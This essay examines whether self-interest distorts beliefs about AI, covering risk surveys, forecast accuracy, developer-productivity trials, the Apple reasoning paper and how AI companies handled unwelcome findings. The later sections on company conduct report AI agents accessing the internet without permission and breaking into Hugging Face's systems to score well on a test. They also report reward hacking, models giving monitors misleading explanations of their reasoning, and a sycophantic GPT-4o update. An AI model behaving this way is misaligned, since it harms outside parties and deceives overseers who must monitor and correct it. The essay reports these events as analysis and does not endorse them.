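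Wording mattered far more in a separate study of the public. *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* reports that changing the question lowered estimates of the danger from 5% to 1 in 15 million. Grace and colleagues, discussing the same research, explain that people gave much lower numbers after seeing examples of the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, since they work with numbers every day.

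O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI, rather than asking for probabilities. Only 3% named existential risks and another 4% problems of alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. The 3% is consistent with the earlier survey's median of 5%, because a researcher can think extinction is 5% likely and still worry more about misinformation, which is already spreading. Since each person could name only one worry, the answers can't show how many would have put extinction second.

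Question wording is a smaller problem when comparing groups that answered the same question, because it would distort a comparison between industry and academia only if the two groups reacted to it differently.

### Who becomes an expert, and who answers

Working in industry is a crude measure of having something to lose. The category includes both a researcher who owns shares in a frontier lab and one who forecasts demand for a supermarket. Some academics also depend on technology companies for funding, as Abdalla and Abdalla found. Even a strong bias at the labs might not show up in a median. If a tenth of the industry respondents worked at frontier labs and all of them answered zero, the industry median would probably still be close to 5%.

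Selection effects can make a job seem to influence beliefs when it doesn't. Suppose a lab offers jobs to 100 researchers, half of whom put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and half at 2%. If the worried half refuse and take university posts, a survey of the 100 will find estimates of 2% at the lab and 20% at the universities, although nobody has changed their mind.

Who joins a lab and who leaves it can also hide a real influence of working there. A lab that advertises its concern for safety might attract people who put the risk from AI at 15%, and working there might gradually lower their estimate to 5%. If academics had been at 5% all along, a survey would find no difference between the two groups. The equal medians that Grace and colleagues reported are consistent with this, and also with no influence at all. Resignations complicate the comparison further, because the average level of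 worry at a lab falls when someone as worried as Jacob Coxon leaves.

Selection could also explain why safety researchers are so much more worried than others, since people who think the danger is small have little reason to make a career of reducing it. Participants in the online discussion pointed out that selection may have the opposite effect among superforecasters, because those who came to think the danger was serious may have left forecasting to work on it.

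The people who take part in these studies may also differ from those who don't. Grace and colleagues heard from 15% of the researchers they contacted, Field from 10%, and O'Donovan and colleagues from 7.6%. Grace and colleagues checked whether this had skewed their results and found no sign of a large effect. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored their invitation because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking for more work. She suspects that such surveys attract junior researchers and people who are keen to be heard. In the forecasting tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

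A better survey would question researchers when they apply to a frontier lab and again two years later, whether or not they were hired. The fairest comparison would be between those who narrowly got a job and those who narrowly missed one, since both groups wanted to work there and probably began with similar beliefs. If those who were hired had become less worried about AI risk than those who weren't, the job would be the most likely reason.

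## Who revised their views as AI improved

Many forecasts of what AI would be able to do by 2026 can now be checked, unlike forecasts about human extinction. If interests distorted beliefs about AI in a simple way, people who profit from AI should have overestimated what it would be able to do, and people with nothing to gain should have made the most accurate forecasts.

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, checked 18 months of forecasts for *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly.

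| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
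| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. He had assumed a pace between the fast progress that began in 2024 and the slower trend before it, and says he corrected this by the end of 2025. AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

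Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd chose which forecasts to check, though, and his verdict on company leaders is looser than the rest. He says that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months, and a prediction that takes three times as long as promised is arguably more than a little wrong.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, underestimated AI revenue. It expected the largest AI company to have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd still counts it among the most accurate forecasts, because events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. Despite that record, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, questioned their own methods. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists "huge weaknesses" in how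 they had been predicting when AI would automate coding, and tries other methods. Their forecast dates moved only slightly earlier.

Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected AI to overtake human workers soon. Three-quarters of them gave at least a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. They were slightly too high on one coding test and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. They forecast revenue of $16 billion for three leading labs, about half the actual $30.4 billion, and overestimated how many Americans would call technology the country's most important problem.

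These forecasters gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. This suggests that alarm wasn't driving their forecasts, since it should have led them to exaggerate the dangers. Epoch AI suspects that some of them wrongly expected the company to avoid reporting the increase.

Overconfidence was common whatever people believed. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, asked readers of his website for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow that no result could fall within more than half of them.

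### The people with least at stake

Superforecasters don't sell AI or campaign against it, yet their forecasts about AI had the largest errors. This counts against the view that people's interests explain most mistakes about AI.

One reply is that company leaders were lucky. A chief executive who needs investors will predict rapid progress whether or not it is coming, so she will look well informed whenever it comes. Her predictions should then fail where change was slow, as at least one leader's did. Sam Altman expected GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to disrupt software businesses very quickly. In Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong*, he concedes that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines" and blames the economy's inertia. His optimism was nearly right about the models but wrong about their effects. One executive's admission is weak evidence, but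 it fits the luck explanation better than the idea that leaders are good forecasters.

Company leaders also see unreleased models. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had estimated its progress at 1.7 times the earlier pace, and that METR's estimate was 1.9 times because it included unreleased models. An executive who knows about such models could be biased and still judge AI progress more accurately than an unbiased outsider.

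The superforecasters' mistake seems to reflect habit more than motive. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters entered a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that now have answers, including some about how well AI would do on four benchmarks, one of which was the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given the actual results on those benchmarks an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%.

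Experts did worse than superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, experts by more. Superforecasters expected less change than experts did in both AI and green technology, which made them less accurate than experts on AI and more accurate on green technology. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, and individuals in neither group beat a formula that assumed nothing would change. The superforecasters' general expectation of slow change looks like a prior rather than motivated resistance, since they had no obvious reason to want slow progress in AI, hydrogen and carbon capture alike.

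Superforecasters have one interest in the matter, because AI now competes with them. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time. But the human entrants shared a prize of only $5,000, so any bias would have to come more from pride than from money.

Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, changed his mind within about a year. In 2025 he argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters and might be the wrong tool for the job, because he doubted that they could produce insights at the edge of human knowledge. Language models then solved important open problems in mathematics, and in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) dropped that doubt and said they were now close to the best human forecasters.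 He also now works with a company that builds AI forecasters, so his interests changed along with the evidence.

### What months of argument changed

The 2022 tournament also tested whether participants would persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few did, although they were offered money to do so. At the end, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

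Participants gave some mundane reasons for this. They argued through comment threads, and one often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. About half of the experts dropped out. Other participants suspected that dividing people into teams had made them stubborn.

In a 2023 adversarial collaboration by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, sceptics of AI catastrophe and experts worried about it spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried expert 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed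 their views.

The two groups' changes are similar when measured in odds, although the worried group's looks much larger. The sceptics' odds rose by a fifth and the worried group's fell by a quarter.

Both groups looked for questions whose answers would change their minds, mostly ones that could be answered by 2030. One of the best would close only about 5% of the gap between them. The groups agreed that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100, giving median probabilities of 90% and 88%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450, so tests of AI systems in 2030 can settle little of that disagreement.

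The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would take notice if METR or a similar group found that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. An honest doubter would say what could change their mind, as these sceptics did, but the commitment will mean little until someone checks whether they kept it.

The superforecasters did not change their minds more easily than the other group, which counts against one reader's explanation of the results. This reader thought the superforecasters were freer to change their minds because they would lose almost nothing by moving from 0.1% to 2%, whereas people who work on AI safety are among the most important people in history if they are right. The study's researchers also raise motivated cognition as a possible cause. They found that both groups would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. This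 could be sensible deference to people whose judgement they trust, or each person could be waiting for the others, as in Bénabou's model.

### The programmers who thought they were faster

METR, whose independence David Sacks disputes, also produced the best-known evidence that AI was less useful than people thought. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used a code editor called Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers then estimated

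S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

after adjusting for how long each task had looked likely to take. S came out at +19%, with a margin of error from +2% to +39%. Beforehand, the programmers had predicted −24%, and afterwards they still believed it had been −20%. On a job that would have taken two hours without AI, they spent about 2 hours 23 minutes and thought they had spent 1 hour 36.

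They forecast the time individual tasks would take fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they got the direction of AI's effect on those times wrong.

A wish to believe in AI may not explain this, because people with different interests made the same mistake. Machine learning experts, some of them from frontier labs, predicted that AI would cut the time by 38%, and economists, mostly academics, predicted 39%. Some programmers also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work feel quicker. To check, researchers could show programmers recordings of strangers at work and ask how long each task took. If the programmers also underestimated the strangers' times with AI, pride in their own productivity could not be the cause.

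Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from programmers working on large, mature projects they already knew well. Some of the reception was less careful. Fortune presented the trial as a challenge to the dominant story about AI and efficiency. Davison interviewed PJ Hagerty of IBM for *Does AI really make coding faster?*, and Hagerty responded by complaining that companies were cashing in on hype. Hagerty's colleague Chris Hay thought the result was relevant but no reason to call AI useless.

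AI enthusiasts could fairly object that METR's study had only sixteen participants, but earlier studies had flaws too. Becker and colleagues point out that one study reporting a 56% gain had asked programmers to build a very basic web server. Anyone who accepted that study but complained that METR's tasks were unrepresentative was judging the studies' methods by their results.

In METR's next trial, which began in August 2025, 57 programmers submitted more than 800 tasks of their own choosing, and METR randomly decided which ones they could do with AI. AI cut the time by 18% for programmers returning from the original trial and by 4% for new recruits, but both margins of error included zero. METR (2026) called the data unreliable because between 30% and 50% of the programmers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Others had refused to take part, perhaps partly because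 METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The true time savings were therefore probably larger.

Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, rightly objected to posts that presented the later trial as proof of an 18% gain. The original trial may have had a milder form of the same problem, since programmers who relied heavily on AI had less reason to join it. A consistent reader would discount both trials, the later one more heavily. Nobody has recorded how the same readers judged the two, so the number who applied a double standard is unknown.

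METR's staff seem to have learned from the first result. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast and their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. They may have corrected for the earlier error or overcorrected for it. METR could check public work from two of the seven people who claimed the most extreme gains, and both had exaggerated.

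The evidence had changed a great deal by late 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's coding agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. METR's November report found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic staff estimated that AI let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR still treated such estimates as very weak evidence, according to Infobae.

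The report also surprised METR, whose team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to TheZvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. TheZvi adds that anyone making a large revision now had probably misjudged things before. In July, METR staff member Kwa (2026) had already argued from Anthropic's figures on merged code that AI had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, while noting that colleagues disagreed. In 16 months METR had announced one result that made AI look weak and another that made it look strong, which would be hard to explain by a preference for either conclusion. The public has to trust METR's judgement on the second result because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

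### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models, the kind that write out a long chain of working before they answer. They used four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty they could raise in steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a stack of disks must be moved between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on the easy versions, and reasoning models did better on the medium ones. Both kinds scored zero on the hard versions. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed completely, those models began to write less working, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

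Some of the collapse came from the test. In a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river, the versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, and the researchers had marked the models wrong for failing to find one. The Tower of Hanoi has a different problem. With n disks it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list every one without a mistake. If a model gets each move right with probability p, then

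chance of a perfect answer = p^(2ⁿ − 1)

A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has an 88% chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake with seven disks, 36% with ten and 2% with 12. Its ability is the same throughout, but a graph of its success rate makes it appear to collapse. With a few more disks, the list of moves becomes too long for the model to print.

These objections don't explain all of the paper's results. A model that could solve a five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, failed a solvable river crossing that takes only 11. The Apple team suspected that the models had seen fewer examples of river crossings in training. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated some of the tests and found support for both sides. Once they removed the impossible river crossings, the models easily solved very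 large ones. But the models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, where the length of the answer was not the only obstacle.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had argued for decades that neural networks handle unfamiliar problems poorly, asked whether the paper was a knockout blow for large language models. He acknowledged that people also make mistakes with eight disks, and he later answered the main objections, so he engaged with the method. Many others who shared the paper evidently had not tried the river puzzles.

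Some critics of Apple's paper were no more careful than its admirers. Several pointed out that Apple was behind in AI and had published just before its annual developer conference, which is relevant to Apple's motives but not to the puzzle results. The most widely shared rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, listed an Anthropic model as its lead author. Alex Lawsen, the human co-author, later said he had meant it as a joke and that it contained mistakes. The rebuttal was right about the impossible river crossings, but many of the people who shared it had not checked it closely either.

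The reactions to the Apple paper match the pattern that Lord, Ross and Lepper found with capital punishment, but they are weaker evidence of bias. People who share a paper online tend to be the ones it pleases, so their posts show little about how everyone else read it. Some critics also had a good reason to be suspicious, since they had watched the same models solve harder problems. Researchers could test for bias directly by giving readers the same method with results in which the models succeed, and seeing who notices that some of the puzzles are impossible.

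In November 2025 Meyerson and colleagues published *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, which reports a solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, a puzzle that takes 1,048,575 moves. They split the puzzle into single moves, gave the model the strategy, and had several copies vote on each step. The result suggests that accumulated small errors were a large part of the original failure, though it doesn't show that one model could have solved the puzzle alone. The mathematical results of 2026 are harder to reconcile with the claim that these systems only appear to reason. In July 2025 Marcus had called a forecast of such progress by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, "pure fantasy". Todd names Schmidt as one of the few people who predicted it.

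## How AI companies have treated unwelcome findings

It is harder for outsiders to see how companies treat unwelcome findings from their own staff than to check a public forecast or rerun a published puzzle. They usually learn of such findings because someone leaked a message or left, or because something went wrong in public. Several cases, most of them at OpenAI, are documented well enough to compare with the five explanations for the hypothetical launch: biased belief, concealment, sales talk, a warning that never reached the people in charge, and reasonable doubt.

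### Google and "Stochastic Parrots"

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's research team on AI ethics, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with the linguist Emily Bender and others. They warned about the energy used to train large language models, the prejudices that the models picked up from internet text, and readers' tendency to see understanding in fluent sentences. Google had already built such models into its search engine.

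In November managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She set conditions, including being told who had criticised the paper, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet them. Google replied in early December that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says the company fired her. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell for copying files out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

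Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said it was submitted for approval a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. A fair-minded reviewer could have raised both points. But Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote at the time that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive information and never for the quality of the literature review. Researchers are also usually asked to add missing references rather than withdraw the paper.

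Biased belief fits best, though there is little evidence that reviewers held this paper to a stricter standard than other papers. If they did, they behaved much like the coffee drinkers in Kunda's experiment. Dean gave detailed objections to colleagues who were well able to judge them, so he probably believed them. That makes sales talk a weaker explanation, although the managers may only have wanted to keep Google's name off criticism of its products, whatever they thought of that criticism. Concealment is a poor fit because the paper mostly reviewed published research and Google had few facts to hide.

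### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI reviewed what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before OpenAI launched the update, its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the experts who try each new model before release said it felt slightly off. They were worried about its tone and style, but nobody flagged sycophancy by name. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its launch tests measured it. The company considered holding the update back because of the testers' concerns, but released it because users had liked it. By the Sunday after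 release, OpenAI had recognized its mistake, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

Reasonable doubt fits this case best. The testers' warning was vague, and two sets of numbers pointed the other way. But the numbers were weaker evidence than they looked. Suppose users would like 80% of updates that really help them and 90% of updates that merely flatter them. Learning that users like an update is then slightly more likely if it flatters, with

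R = 80/90 ≈ 0.9

for the claim that it helps. Someone who was 70% confident in the update should have dropped to about 67% on hearing the good news. The problem was worse for this update because OpenAI had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, so a test of whether users approved was checking it against something it had learned to produce.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to trust its users' approval. A company without that bias would sometimes hold back a popular update because its testers disliked it, and OpenAI promised in the review to start doing so. OpenAI wrote the review about its own error while customers were complaining, and an honest oversight was the most comfortable explanation it could give. But it also disclosed the awkward fact that its testers had objected, which outsiders might otherwise never have learned.

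### Departures from the economics team

In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reproduces the opening of the article, which relied on four anonymous sources. The sources said the change had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team, including Tom Cunningham's in September. In a parting message, Cunningham described a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm".

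Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal memo that he didn't object to discussing hard subjects. But he wrote that OpenAI was "an actor in the world" as well as a research institution, and that because it was responsible for what its technology did, it should build solutions as well as raise problems. The company publicly denied suppressing anything. A spokesman quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) said that it had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist. That doesn't answer the complaint, because a larger team could still publish only welcome results.

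If the four sources are right, the case is best described as concealment, since a company can only hold back a finding that it knows about. But neither account names a finished study that OpenAI refused to publish. Researchers may instead have stopped proposing studies that they expected to cause trouble. If so, there was no finding to hide, and the case is closer to McGoey's strategic ignorance.

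Kwon may have meant what he wrote, but a rule that problems should come with solutions would delay bad news more than good news, because a finding that AI saves people time needs no solution. A list of every project the team started, with its results and what happened to it, would show whether those with unwelcome results were dropped or withheld more often. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, made a similar complaint when he left in October 2024, so the problem may predate the economics team's dispute.

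### Warnings before the intrusion at Hugging Face

The most serious case involved OpenAI's tests of its models in 2026. A New York Times investigation, republished by the Indian site DT Next, found that two employees had emailed top executives months before the July intrusion at Hugging Face, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to proceed as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that no extra precautions followed. The newspaper, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, saw the messages.

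Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that an internal OpenAI team noticed around the end of May that agents were accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop. In July the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to score well on a test. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face contained the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

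OpenAI (2026) disclosed the intrusion on 21 July and asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to assess how the models had behaved. In its August technical report, the company conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting results by means they weren't supposed to use.

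The June alert seems not to have reached senior enough staff. It may also be an example of what Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance, since OpenAI staff had already seen similar behaviour in May, and it had caused no obvious harm.

The emails are different because they reached top executives. In the newspaper's account, the executives answered the warning with a deadline, and didn't dispute it or keep it from anyone. They may have thought the risk was small, for good reasons or bad ones, or they may have believed the employees and judged that a delay would be worse. None of the five explanations covers the second possibility, in which a manager accepts the evidence, hides nothing and goes ahead. That would be a choice about risk rather than motivated reasoning. Even proof that the executives had been careless would not establish that they were in denial.

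OpenAI's reactions to outsiders are easier to classify. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He was criticising the researchers without addressing whether they were right. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September a report from another group of researchers made no progress until one of them contacted friends at the company and Stuckey, who responded well. The first incident suggests some resistance, while the second looks like a problem with how reports were handled. An OpenAI spokesman said that the company took every concern seriously and acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers reported.

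OpenAI did heed a later warning. After new safeguards failed to keep a model off the internet, it paused training of its most advanced models and decided not to release one called GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised security concerns. But ignoring such concerns had become much riskier for the company since the Hugging Face incident, so its response is weak evidence of how it weighed them in the spring.

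### Three dismissals

At the start of October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company refers to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but does not say what it was. OpenAI says it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that each of the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

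The researchers call these reasons a pretext. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, which carries NPR's report, Korbak says a manager told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and gave him nothing in writing. He added in a post, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three wrote in an open letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. Wang says OpenAI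 cited her access to an executive's email. She says she had needed the access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

Some facts favour the company. Hundreds of OpenAI employees, including its chief scientist, had signed a public warning in July and kept their jobs. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. But OpenAI dismissed three people at the same time, all of them central to outside scrutiny of its models, and has not explained what they did. The company said it strongly agreed with their requests to keep outside auditors, preserve the ability to monitor models and let staff talk to other safety researchers. TheZvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would have said this whether or not it meant it. He mostly sides with the researchers but accepts that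 a company can have legal reasons for not explaining a dismissal.

Both versions could be partly true, if the three broke a rule that OpenAI doesn't usually enforce. To find out, one could check how OpenAI treated employees who mishandled similar information but had not criticised the company. If it only warned them, the researchers' version would be much more likely, and the case would be close to concealment. It would be an unusual kind, because METR had already published its findings in August, so the dismissals could only discourage later disclosures. They may do that even if OpenAI is telling the truth, because employees who don't know what is allowed have good reason to avoid even permitted disclosures. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

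### Disputes over unreleased models

On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios, which had spoken to more than two dozen people, reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing about models too powerful to release. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some thought the problems were fixable and others wanted training to stop. Their two main worries were that training models by rewarding them for passing tests can teach them to cheat, and that the most advanced models had begun to give their human monitors misleading explanations of their reasoning.

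Several sources also thought that some executives had lost touch with the risks, according to TMZ's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026), which would mean that those executives either hadn't heard the evidence or had discounted it. Others feared that leaders would put profits before safety, which an executive could do while understanding the danger. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* notes that Axios neither named these employees nor gave the executives' answer to the charge about profits.

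Both companies responded to the general point. OpenAI said that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal didn't make it safe, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Six days later Amodei announced the delay in training Anthropic's next model. Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they are a small fraction of the many thousands of people who work at the two companies, and they are probably more worried than most.

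### Companies that published bad news about themselves

AI companies publish a good deal that makes their products look dangerous, which is the strongest evidence against a general habit of denial. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused in April to release Mythos to the public because the model was so good at finding security flaws. In August the company published a 186-page risk report that covered a stronger model, known only as Model 2, that outsiders could not otherwise have known about.

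These disclosures were less damaging to the companies than they might seem. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic explained that Model 2 was an exploratory version it had never meant to sell, and staff were using it heavily for their own work. Anthropic also concluded that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Such warnings can also serve as advertising, as Ng argued. A company gets no such benefit from admitting to poor security or a chatbot that flatters users, so OpenAI's two reviews of its own mistakes are better evidence of candour than any warning about Mythos. But OpenAI had little choice about the second review. Hugging Face had already gone to the police, and by the time the technical report came out, the attorney general of Alabama had sent a subpoena.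 Two independent research firms also published reports on the same day, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

A company can also publish a finding but change how it had promised to respond. In its safety policy, the preparedness framework, OpenAI had pledged to pause development at the top risk level, "critical", until it had better controls. In August it slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was at the critical level for cybersecurity, and said in the same announcement that it would soon release the model broadly, with the most powerful cybersecurity capabilities limited at first to trusted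 testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

OpenAI announced the result itself, so it cannot have been denying it. Restricting the dangerous abilities may have been the sort of control the policy called for, and rules written before such models existed probably needed revising. But a company that rewrites its limits just as a model reaches them invites the same suspicion as the invented lab that raised its limit from two failures to five. OpenAI could have reduced that suspicion by asking people who had not seen Astra's results to write the new limits.

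### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research and could then advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI progress.

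The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list of signatories on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), when it had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The list included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned six weeks later. The table gives a slightly later count by Andrew Trask, quoted in TheZvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
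|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The percentages are rough because Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn. They also don't measure the share of staff who are worried, since many people never sign letters. Some who signed this one work in sales or recruitment and have no special knowledge of the risk.

The letter makes it hard to argue that people at the frontier labs refuse to admit the danger, but it is poor evidence that they accept unwelcome findings about their own employers. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories ask a government to act, but the letter commits no company to anything. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked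 to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. An executive could sign the letter sincerely and still think his own company's tests were safe enough.

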